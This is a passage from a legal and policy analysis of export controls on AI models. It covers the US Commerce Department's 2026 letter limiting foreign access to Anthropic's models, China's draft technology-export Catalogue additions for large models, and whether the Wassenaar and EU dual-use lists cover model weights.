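Mayer Brown, in an analysis that Mondaq republished, found two legal grounds in the June letter. One is the risk of diversion to military-intelligence users, under section 744.22(b) of the EAR. The other is section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which deals with emerging technologies.

Section 744.22(b), in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as countries under the strictest American embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance body of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU.

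The provision covers "any item subject to the EAR", whether or not the item is on the control list. Anthropic's weights were subject to the regulations because they were in the United States and unpublished, so Commerce did not need entry 4E091. It also did not have to identify a military project that the models would serve. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* criticises Commerce for not explaining which military-intelligence uses the models enabled, but the regulation also applies when there is a risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, whatever the intended use.

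The worldwide scope is harder to defend, but one argument for it is that the regulation applies to Russian or Chinese military-intelligence users "wherever located". A GRU officer can open an account in Lisbon under a Portuguese name, and Anthropic said it could not check nationality in real time. A requirement limited to customers who gave an address in Russia or China would have missed such an officer, stopping only those who answered honestly.

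The argument also relies on ECRA. Section 4817(b)(1), as codified, requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies, including through interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Congress therefore expected Commerce to use such letters when a technology developed too quickly for ordinary rulemaking.

Commerce still has to show that using a model is an export. Its case is easiest for Anthropic's own staff, since some of the company's engineers can access the weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. The advisory opinions on cloud computing do not protect those engineers. According to Learn Export Compliance, a training company, BIS decided in 2011 that a foreign technician who maintains a cloud provider's servers does not receive a deemed export of the customers' files,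 but that giving the technician other controlled software or technology could still require a licence.

Commerce's best argument that serving customers releases technology rests on distillation, which Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of using on its models. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, Commerce could say that supplying them releases the technology a little at a time. Rozenshtein's argument that a particular answer may itself be controlled technology would strengthen this case, since an answer undoubtedly reaches the user.

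Commerce would also have had a procedural advantage in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge a regulator. A company has to show instead that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. Judges are also often reluctant to second-guess the government about foreign intelligence services.

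### The legal case against it

A customer who asks Fable 5 a question never receives its weights, architecture or source code. Under the reasoning of the 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions, the exchange is therefore not an export, and companies had built their businesses on that reasoning.

The rules on deemed exports support the same conclusion. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one, because neither reveals the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review essay uses another part of these rules against the distillation argument. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, but computers run it as object code, which people mostly cannot. Giving a foreigner in the United States a copy of the object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer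 can, with much effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. It is hard to see why using a program to answer someone's questions would be a deemed export if giving them its object code is not.

The risk of distillation also doesn't justify so broad an order. A student in Toronto who asks for help with an essay isn't distilling anything, and Anthropic can look for accounts that send millions of systematic questions. Treating answers as controlled technology doesn't justify the order's breadth either, since only some answers would qualify. Lutnick's letter placed the requirement on the models, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

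The worldwide requirement also fits badly with the section that Commerce relied on. Section 744.22(b) allows BIS to require a licence for "specific" transfers, but the letter covered every transfer to every foreigner. The same section requires officials to review applications with a presumption of denial. That makes sense for a shipment that may reach Russian military intelligence, but applied literally, it would also have counted against a Canadian hospital or a British bank because of the risk that some other user was a spy. Commerce restored access through an exemption letter instead of the licensing procedure it had invoked.

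The emerging-technology power applies only to technology that the government has identified through a process set out earlier in the same section. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the president must establish a regular process involving the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The process must draw on several sources of information, weigh the effect of controls on development in the United States, and include a period for public comment. Anthropic had released the two models three days before the letter, so the public cannot have commented on them. The four House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed this process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

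Commerce's best answer is that the statute refers to fields of technology, not individual products. In its 2018 consultation, BIS suggested AI as a category but only asked which technologies the government should identify. The narrow control on image-analysis software that followed did not cover anything like Fable 5.

Mayer Brown reads the pending Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, as a sign that BIS lacked this power. A court would probably give this little weight, because one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The three advisory opinions matter more because they remained on the BIS website while Commerce was threatening to prosecute a company for conduct they had described as lawful. Courts are wary of punishing people who had no fair warning that the law had changed.

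Anthropic's possible defence that Fable 5 falls under the exclusion for published software looks weaker. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the exclusion might apply because so many people could use the model. But Anthropic offered the model only as a service and kept the weights to itself, which is close to the opposite of publishing software.

Commerce would probably have won in court on foreign employees with access to the weights and lost on ordinary customers. Even the result on employees is uncertain. The "E" in 4E091 classified weights as technology, not software, and the exclusion for object code applies only to software. A court that thought a weight file was more like a compiled program than a set of instructions could have applied the exclusion to Anthropic's foreign engineers as well.

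Commerce had other legal tools for restricting a service, and these did not require it to claim that access is an export. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts the support Americans may give foreign military-intelligence users, including services, even if nothing is sent abroad. BIS can also issue is-informed notices under that section. Section 744.6 would have been a firmer basis for cutting off suspected intelligence users, though not for banning every foreigner.

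Treasury Department sanctions also extend to services, and those on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which could well include a chatbot's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that no single set of rules squarely supports what Commerce did.

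### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. According to The Next Web (2026), the company asked the judge to set the order aside and signalled that it would also seek an injunction. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other statutes, and that Fable 5's output was informational material that the government could not restrict.

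Anthropic was negotiating with the department every day and wanted its models back quickly, so it had little reason to file a lawsuit that might last months. Legion, a customer with a contract and a stalled product, could sue without putting those talks at risk.

Commerce withdrew the requirement a week after the complaint, which left Legion with nothing for the court to stop. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. The June letter and the three advisory opinions rest on opposite readings of the same regulations. Because no judge ruled on *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, companies have no court decision to help them predict which reading BIS will apply next time.

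### Foreign access in December 2026

No American rule now requires a licence just because a foreigner uses a leading American model through an API. Commerce lifted the only such requirement on 30 June, and entry 4E091, the only listing for closed weights, was removed in November. The November chip rule can affect foreign customers indirectly, when a developer serves Chinese companies from data centres abroad. Sanctions and end-use controls still apply, but how far the controls on items extend to a service depends on the question that Legion's case left open.

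Most decisions about access therefore belong to the developers. They choose the countries in which they sell, and Anthropic has excluded companies under Chinese control, including those based outside China, since September 2025. They also choose how much of a model's ability each customer gets. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model. According to its announcement, Fable 5.2 is generally available, with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2. A security company in Milan, for example, could open an account to use Fable 5.2 but would have to apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

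This division is similar to the one Anthropic drew in June between the public and its chosen partners, but a larger group can now seek the stronger version. Access depends on the customer's work rather than citizenship. Work is easier for a developer to check and bears more directly on the danger, since an American criminal is as much of a threat to a hospital's computers as a foreign one.

The government now influences releases mainly through voluntary arrangements. Anthropic's June commitments give officials an early look at its most capable models. On 29 September several companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for all AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards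 for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps concern how the companies manage risk. They don't determine which foreigners may use a model or give foreign customers a right to keep their access.

Commerce could still send another letter. If anyone sued, it would have to defend a contested reading of the law, but the letter would take effect immediately, before a court could rule. In June, the models were available again before any judge had ruled. A developer that expects another letter has a strong reason to settle its release plans with officials beforehand, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and foreign customers have no part in those talks. The shutdown had already given some allied governments and companies a reason to look for models that Washington could not switch off.

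## What would China's 2026 rules control?

Many of the models that the US government cannot switch off are open-weight Chinese ones. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) proposed requiring licences for the most advanced of these models and for the methods used to make them. Their Announcement No. 48 would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biotechnology. The additions are still a draft, but the announcement also ordered companies to register exports of anything on the draft list, effective the same day.

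### How the Catalogue works

The list is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the government first issued in 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export unlisted technologies freely but must register the contract. The 2023 revision left 24 prohibited and 110 restricted entries, according to Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, a 2025 guide for Chinese technology companies. In July 2025 the ministries removed three entries, mainly on building techniques, and added one on battery materials, according to a commerce ministry statement (商务部, 2025).

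A company that wants to export a restricted technology applies twice. Before signing a contract, it applies to its provincial commerce department, which reviews the technology together with the science authorities and can issue a letter of intent. After signing, it applies for the export licence. The Mondaq guide reports that officials decide case by case, that the public cannot look up the results, and that companies with restricted technology rarely apply.

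Chinese law defines a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside it, through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. This includes licensing a patent or handing over a trade secret, even between two companies in the same group. If an Indian engineer reads restricted source code in a Beijing office, it is unclear whether this counts as an export, whereas American law would treat it as a deemed export. A separate statute, the Export Control Law, is closer to the American rule. It covers dual-use items and applies to Chinese companies and citizens who supply them to foreigners, as Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* explains. The ministries chose to control AI models through the Catalogue instead.

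### TikTok's algorithm and the sale of Manus

AI first entered the Catalogue during a dispute over TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump signed an order that would ban transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, after 45 days. His administration wanted ByteDance to sell TikTok's American assets to an American company. Three weeks later, on 28 August, MOFCOM added two AI technologies to the restricted list, AI interactive interfaces and "personalized information push service technology", according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. The second term describes the kind of system that chooses what each TikTok user sees next. From then on, a sale that included the recommendation system would need Beijing's permission.

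The entry lists techniques for learning users' preferences from very large amounts of data, matching those preferences to content and doing the computation in real time. It does not name TikTok, and read literally, it could cover the recommendation systems of a great many internet companies. The Mondaq guide found, however, that few of them had applied for a licence. The entry is still in the Catalogue. It has made little practical difference to most companies, but officials can rely on it whenever a particular deal concerns them.

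The Manus case involved the sale of a whole company. Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user), had moved to Singapore before Meta signed a deal to buy it in December 2025. MOFCOM reviewed the purchase, and then the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, led a security review that ended in the deal's reversal, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The government relied on its power to review investments. By July 2026 officials were asking companies about adding closer oversight of foreign acquisitions, particularly in agents, to the next Catalogue, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

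### Three tests for a frontier model

Of the 23 AI entries in the October draft, six are prohibited and 17 restricted. The restricted entry on the core technology of large models has the widest effect. It covers model weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), underlying source code, architecture designs, and techniques that make training or running a model more efficient. A company could therefore need a licence to share its training methods with a foreign partner, even if it sends no weights.

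A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three tests.

| Test | Threshold in the draft | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations or more | None; the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters or more | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Ranking | Among the world's top ten in public evaluations | Depends on which rankings officials use |

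The right-hand column follows ChinaTalk, which took its figures from the research group Epoch AI. The compute threshold is the same as in the 2025 American rule, but it alone would not yet have covered any released Chinese model.

The size test covers more models because many Chinese companies use a design called mixture of experts, in which a model activates only a few of its many specialised parts for each token (a word or part of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 2.4 trillion parameters, and the last part of its name indicates that about 95 billion are active at a time. Training such a model on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would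 need 4.3 × 10^26. Their weight files would be equally large, but only the second model would reach the compute threshold.

Developers can avoid a parameter threshold because they decide how many parameters to use. ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory could design a model to stay just under 2 trillion. A laboratory could also get under the threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, but not by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which leaves the number of parameters unchanged. The threshold may also soon cover ordinary flagship models. DeepSeek and Z.ai already have models with about a trillion parameters, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion.

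The ranking test is the hardest to apply. A note in the draft refers to evaluations by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations and by large industrial platforms. These may measure overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency, the number of times users worldwide call the model, or "others". The note names no ranking body, and rankings often differ because they use different tests and formulas. ChinaTalk thinks a place in the top ten on a single narrow measure might be enough to meet the test.

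Counting calls could extend the rules to models that are popular because they are cheap. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gives the example of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which ranked first for use on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. The draft does not confirm that officials would use OpenRouter's figures, but the state news agency Xinhua and the *People's Daily* both cite them as a sign of how popular Chinese models are abroad. Rankings also change from week to week, so a developer could sign a contract while its model was ranked eleventh and have to deliver the weights when it was ranked ninth. The final rules would need to set a date for the test.

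### Models trained on sensitive data

Two other entries depend on the model's training data. The draft would prohibit exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on its "important data". Important data is information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. Core data is a higher category of information that would pose a particularly serious threat if it leaked.

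The new entry would control a model trained on important data even if the data stays in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, gives the example of a company that trains a model on such data in China and delivers only the weights to a foreign customer. Other Chinese laws already govern sending the data itself abroad.

This entry excludes a model trained on important data if the public can lawfully obtain that data. It also excludes a model if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and three further conditions are met: the data has not substantially improved the model's ability to develop core technology in the field concerned, the developer has taken the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. If officials measured the share in tokens, a company that trained on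 30 trillion tokens could include up to 30 billion tokens of important data, roughly 300,000 long books. The size of that allowance helps to explain the extra conditions. Companies may struggle to tell which of their data counts as important, because regulators have worked out detailed definitions only for some industries, with car-making the furthest ahead.

Some press reports combined these entries with the tests for frontier models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) described a restriction on models that were trained on important data and also had 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* kept the entries separate, as the draft does. If a model had to meet both conditions to be restricted, a company could freely export a model with 3 trillion parameters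 as long as it had trained it only on public web pages. The draft restricts that model because of its size, and the 0.1 per cent exclusion does not exempt it, because the exclusion applies only to the entry on important data.

The remaining AI entries cover particular uses and components. The draft would prohibit exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and of agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as defence, core government work and critical infrastructure. Exporters would need a licence for technology that helps find software vulnerabilities, since defenders use it too. Exporters would also need a licence for agents that reach set levels in measures such as task depth and success rate, some designs for AI chips and memory chips, and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors. Colville's list of restricted items also includes systems that translate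 languages spoken in China.

### What stays outside the controls

MOFCOM published a question-and-answer statement with the announcement, which IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export, and that the central question in each case was whether restricted technology moved out of China. Foreign customers could therefore use a restricted model through an API, an app, a web page or online software without this counting as an export. The US Commerce Department took the same view of remote access until its June letter to Anthropic. Chinese law had been unclear on the point before the statement, and the 2025 Mondaq guide had warned that calling an algorithm remotely from abroad might be a technology export.

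The ministry mentioned only restricted models when it described the exclusion, so it has not said whether a foreigner could use a prohibited one, such as a model trained on core data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a company that sends controlled files or technical documents along with its service would have to assess those separately. The exclusion also covers "lightweight" models that run on a user's own device, but the ministry has not defined the term in detail. A small model on a phone probably qualifies, but a compressed copy of a very large model on a company's own server might not.

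The controls would also exclude technology already in the public domain, for example through open release or academic papers. This exclusion covers Kimi K3's weights, but not unpublished training code or data-preparation software.

Publishing a new restricted model would count as an export but would qualify for an "automatic licence". The ministry proposes the same treatment for other exports, including those to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, and those for joint research that uses foreign resources or for work on international standards. It said exporters could, in essence, export as soon as they report. It also promised more help with exports among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making.

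Nobody yet knows how automatic licences for technology would work. Colville notes that China's Foreign Trade Law provides automatic licences for goods, which the government uses to monitor trade, but that no procedure exists for technology. For imported goods, the wait is usually ten working days. A similar wait would matter little to a company that plans its releases months ahead, but it would matter more to one trying to publish before a competitor.

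### Registration since October

The licence rules will have no force until the ministries adopt the revised Catalogue. Until then, a company must register with MOFCOM before it exports any technology on the draft list, including under deals that it had begun but not finished by 16 October. The announcement requires registration in four cases:

- transfer of ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
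- permission to use Chinese technology abroad, for example a licence for a model's weights;
- a change that makes a foreign party the owner or actual controller of the technology;
- any other case that MOFCOM specifies.

The company itself decides whether its technology is on the list. It reports the recipient and their country, the purpose and the price, according to *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a summary of the announcement by the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通. None of the first three cases clearly describes posting a model on a public website. But the form also has a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases and to sharing code within a corporate group.

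At least two developers have registered. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a 22 October report by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account run by the state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedure and then gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. The report came six days after the requirement began, so registration did not take them long. But it is a state outlet's account of two well-known companies, and gives little evidence of how officials would treat a smaller firm or a less welcome export.

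### A successor to Kimi K3

Suppose Moonshot AI finishes a successor to Kimi K3, here called Alder, with 4 trillion parameters. Training took 6 × 10^25 operations and used no core or important data. Alder falls below the compute threshold, but it has twice as many parameters as the size test requires, so its core technology is restricted.

| Route abroad | Under the interim rules | If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged |
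|---|---|---|
| API service from servers in China | Probably no registration | No licence |
| Open release of the weights | Registration, judging by DeepSeek and MiniMax | Automatic licence |
| A copy on a foreign customer's server | Registration | Ordinary licence |
| Sale of Moonshot to a foreign company | Registration | Probably an ordinary licence |

**API service.** If a bank in Kenya opens an account and sends Alder questions, the weights stay in China, so Moonshot needs no licence. If Moonshot puts a copy in its own data centre in Singapore to give faster answers, the copy is an export, even though Moonshot still controls it. That copy should qualify for an automatic licence. A copy on rented servers is less certain to qualify, because they are not the provider's "own cloud", in the ministry's phrase. Z.ai, for example, already offers its models through Amazon Web Services. The ministry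 gave the own-cloud case as one of several situations with "relatively controllable" risk, so it could also accept rented servers.

**Open release.** Moonshot applies for an automatic licence and publishes Alder's weights, which are then in the public domain and outside the controls. Moonshot's unpublished training code is still restricted. If a foreign company later asks for the code to train a similar model, Moonshot will need an ordinary licence to share it.

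A Polish insurer wants to run Moonshot's Alder model on its own machines so that its customers' records never leave the building. If Moonshot has not published the weights, it has to apply to the provincial commerce department before signing the contract and again afterwards, and officials may refuse. If Moonshot published the weights even a day earlier, the insurer can download them without anyone's permission. The American rule of January 2025 had a similar effect. In China, this gives companies another reason to publish, because selling private copies to business customers would take longer.

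**Sale of the company.** Unlike American export regulations, the Chinese announcement requires registration when a foreign party takes control of listed technology, even if the technology stays in China. ChinaTalk expects that under the final rules a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus would need an export licence, and that a company could not avoid this by moving its headquarters abroad first. That is probably right, but the law is not fully settled. The law firm Han Kun has said that technology-export reviews extend to foreign investment and mergers, but that many questions still await clarification. Provincial officials have disagreed about whether buying shares transfers technology. Some think it can, while others think it does so only when an investor contributes technology in return for shares or when ownership of the technology itself changes. National Law Review's *China's Proposed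 Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists minority investments among the open questions, so it is unclear whether a foreign fund that bought 15 per cent of Moonshot with a seat on the board would have to wait for a licence.

### Paperwork or a lever

Officials present the revision as routine. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who said that the government had to keep the Catalogue up to date and that companies could still export restricted technology lawfully. There is good evidence that the controls are mild, since they do not cover API services, open releases are to receive automatic licences, and the registrations of DeepSeek and MiniMax went through within days.

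The draft is also milder than some ideas officials had raised. In July they asked companies whether to bar foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. The October draft would give automatic licences to Chinese companies that send designs abroad for manufacture.

Others see the rules as a means of pressure that Beijing can use later. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that the government is making clear that it can shut off its open models, though it is not doing so. Colville also expects open releases to continue, and thinks officials mainly want to monitor them. But he points out that the ministries could use the same mechanism to delay, block or redirect the best models. He cites China's April 2025 rare earth controls, under which MOFCOM disrupted supplies worldwide by processing ordinary licences slowly. A government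 may therefore be able to hold back a model by delaying a licence instead of refusing it.

The rare-earth controls are only partly comparable. MOFCOM required ordinary licences for rare earths, while the draft promises automatic ones for open releases. Factories also need new shipments of rare earths every month, whereas users could keep running the last Kimi model even if Beijing withheld the next one. The pressure would fall first on Chinese developers, who would need the ministry's cooperation for every major release.

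Which reading is right depends on details that the ministries have not published. If officials had to approve an open release within a few days and could refuse only on stated grounds, the licence would work much like a notification requirement. Without a deadline or listed grounds, each release would be at officials' discretion. It is also unclear which technology the rules would cover. On 20 October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes AI models run more efficiently. Colville thinks DeepInfer might be covered even though it is not a model, because the draft restricts techniques for running a covered model faster and DeepInfer works with the popular DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. ChinaTalk notes that the exclusion for public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

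The public comment period ended on 15 November, and by 6 December 2026 the ministries had not announced a final version. The government took a year to adopt the revision it published in draft in December 2022, and six months to adopt the battery entry it consulted on in January 2025. At the same pace, the AI entries would take effect between April and October 2027. The ministries may change the thresholds before then, and companies have to keep registering their exports until the revised Catalogue is in force.

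## Do existing multilateral regimes cover AI models?

The American and Chinese measures are national, but most other advanced economies base their dual-use controls on lists negotiated by groups of states, and none of those lists has an entry for model weights. An exporter may still need a licence if it built a model for a task connected with a listed item, or if its government suspects the buyer of planning a prohibited use. Neither case covers the ordinary sale of a general-purpose model.

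### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

Four groups of supplier states keep export control lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) and the Missile Technology Control Regime deal with weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods such as computers and telecommunications equipment. A general entry on AI models would fit most naturally on the Wassenaar list.

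Wassenaar is not a treaty, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) classes it as soft law, which relies on transparency, peer pressure and shared norms instead of legal enforcement. Experts from the member states negotiate changes to the control list during the year, and a plenary meeting in Vienna, normally in December, adopts them if no member objects. Each member then writes the list into its own law and decides its own licence applications. Members tell each other about sales they have refused, but one member's refusal does not bind the others.

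The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Russia and all the EU states except Cyprus. China, which is not a member, applied in the 2000s. Bromley and Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) write that the application stalled because members still worried about Chinese proliferation, and that China then lost interest. Woodward and Rogoyski report that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from the United States and China, so only one of the two leading countries is a member.

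Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and can veto proposals. Since 2022 Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals, and Bromley and Maletta call Russia's vetoes arguably the regimes' most significant problem. Members can still change the control list when Russia doesn't object. In December 2025 they revised the entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and deleted some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. American interest has also faded. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

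Russia's membership creates another problem. The issue brief *Export Controls Beyond Security* says Russia has reportedly used the regime's information-sharing to collect intelligence. A government that wanted to control a model because of the harm it could do to computer networks might not want to explain its reasons to a group that includes Russia.

### Is a weight file software or technology?

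The EU copies the control lists of Wassenaar and the other regimes into Annex I of its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) sets out the version of Annex I in force until 19 November 2026. The annex divides controlled items into goods, software and technology, and a weight file does not fit neatly into either software or technology.

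Software means a collection of programs, and a program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process". Weights are numbers that a program uses, not instructions. An exporter who ships them with the code that runs them, however, is clearly shipping software too. Technology means specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods. Kolja Brockmann, also of SIPRI, thinks this definition could "conceivably" include trained models, since it covers formulae, tables and technical data.

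Whether a model counts as software or technology matters less than it seems, because controls on both generally depend on a link to another listed item. Apart from entries for particular programs, the list covers software only if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed product. It covers technology only if it is "required", meaning that it is peculiarly responsible for the product's controlled performance.

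Suppose an engine maker trains a small model on its own test data to design turbine compressors, and the designs reach the performance level that the EU began to control in November 2026. The weights may well be "required" technology, in which case sending them to India would need a licence. A general-purpose model trained on every turbine textbook would not qualify, even if an engineer could get a similar design out of it with enough effort. Brockmann notes that arms producers often collect and label their own training data, which makes cases like the engine maker's easier to identify. He also finds that some states interpret these tests more strictly than others.

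A few entries come closer to AI than the rest.

| Entry in the EU list | What it covers | Could it cover a model? |
|---|---|---|
| 4A004, neural computers | Machines whose hardware changes the strength of its own connections | No, because it covers devices |
| 3D006, chip-design software | Tools specially designed for chips with the most advanced transistors | Perhaps, if the developer built the model for that job |
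| 4D004, intrusion tools | Software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software" | Perhaps, if the developer trained the model to write such code |
| 4A507, advanced computers | Computers that contain listed high-performance chips | No, although a large model may need one to run |

The older controls on computers also miss most AI computing. They use a measure called adjusted peak performance, which counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, while AI developers mostly use shorter numbers. A chip that handles nothing longer than 32 bits has an adjusted peak performance of zero, however fast it is. Like the American rules, the EU's newer chip entries use total processing performance (TPP), which also counts calculations on shorter numbers.

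The list doesn't cover published weights, because it exempts software and technology "in the public domain". The American rules exclude them too. A copyright notice doesn't change this, but a licence that forbids users to share the file probably would. The list also exempts software that anyone can buy from stock and install without much help. If a new entry classed weights as software, a developer might avoid the control by selling the file online to anyone. The drafters could prevent that by classing weights as technology, as BIS did with 4E091, or by excluding them from the exemption, as the list already does for encryption.

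The newest version of the annex took effect on 20 November 2026. None of the changes described in the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) concerns AI models. Most of the additions cover chips for data centres and the equipment that makes them.

### National lists and catch-all powers

Governments can restrict exports of unlisted items through catch-all controls, which American lawyers call end-use controls. Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, an exporter needs a licence if its national authority tells it that an item may be intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it to the authority.

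The developer of Hazel, the invented French model that the 2025 American rule would have controlled, could sell a copy of the weights to a hospital in Brazil without a licence. It would need one to supply them for a weapon that Myanmar's army was building, because the EU has an arms embargo on Myanmar. It is less clear whether the same applies to China, because the EU's 1989 embargo was a political declaration by heads of government. The notice that triggers Article 4 resembles an American is-informed letter, but it depends on a suspected use of a particular export. A European government would therefore struggle to use it against every foreign user of a model at once, as Commerce did with its June letter.

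Member states can impose stricter controls on their own. The European Commission (2026) records that Flanders and Wallonia require a licence as soon as an exporter has grounds for suspecting one of the Article 4 uses. Article 9 lets a state add items to its own control list for reasons of public security or human rights, and Article 10 lets other members require licences for the same items. France could therefore list closed weights without waiting for the EU, and Germany could rely on the French entry to stop a particular German export. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published the latest set of national lists in July.

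Since leaving the EU, Britain has kept a control list that follows the regimes' lists, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025). The list has no entry for model weights, and a June 2026 reform of open licences did not change the control lists. The barristers' chambers 3PB describes the treatment of weights as an evolving area in which regulators decide case by case. A British developer with doubts about a buyer therefore has to ask the government.

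Japan, South Korea and Canada also base their lists on those of the regimes, and each has a catch-all for unlisted items. Canada's catch-all, item 5505 on its control list, covers goods and technology that may end up in weapons of mass destruction. The Netherlands applies the EU annex and Article 4, and has its own list. These four governments' best-known additions since 2023 concern chipmaking machines, advanced chips and quantum computers. The Swedish Government has named AI among the technologies that make export-control work more urgent, and Sweden introduced a national dual-use list in November 2025.

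### Intrusion software and the cost of a loose definition

Wassenaar has tried once before to control software because of what it can do to other people's computers. By 2013, journalists and researchers had shown that European companies were selling governments tools for breaking into phones and laptops, and that some of those governments had used them on dissidents. In December 2013, Wassenaar's members added an entry on "intrusion software" to its control list.

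"Intrusion software" means software that is specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either extracts or alters data or makes a program run externally supplied instructions. The drafters controlled the systems that generate, operate or deliver it, and the technology for developing it. They left out intrusion software itself because controlling it would have made the victim of a virus an exporter whenever the virus spread.

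Security researchers objected to the last part because reporting a flaw usually involves sharing technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher proves the flaw exists by writing code that exploits it, then explains that code to the company that has to fix the flaw.

The EU put the entry into force at the end of 2014 with little public argument. BIS published its draft in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, along with strong criticism. The draft would have required a licence for every country except Canada, with a policy of refusing tools that used undisclosed flaws. Because of the deemed-export rule, it could also have applied to a conversation between two colleagues in the same American office. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, to continue ordinary security work. Later that year Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking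 contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of complying with the new controls.

BIS dropped the draft, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology controls and to exclude ordinary software updates from the software controls. The United States brought the controls into force in March 2022, more than eight years after agreeing to them, with a licence exception that allows most defensive work.

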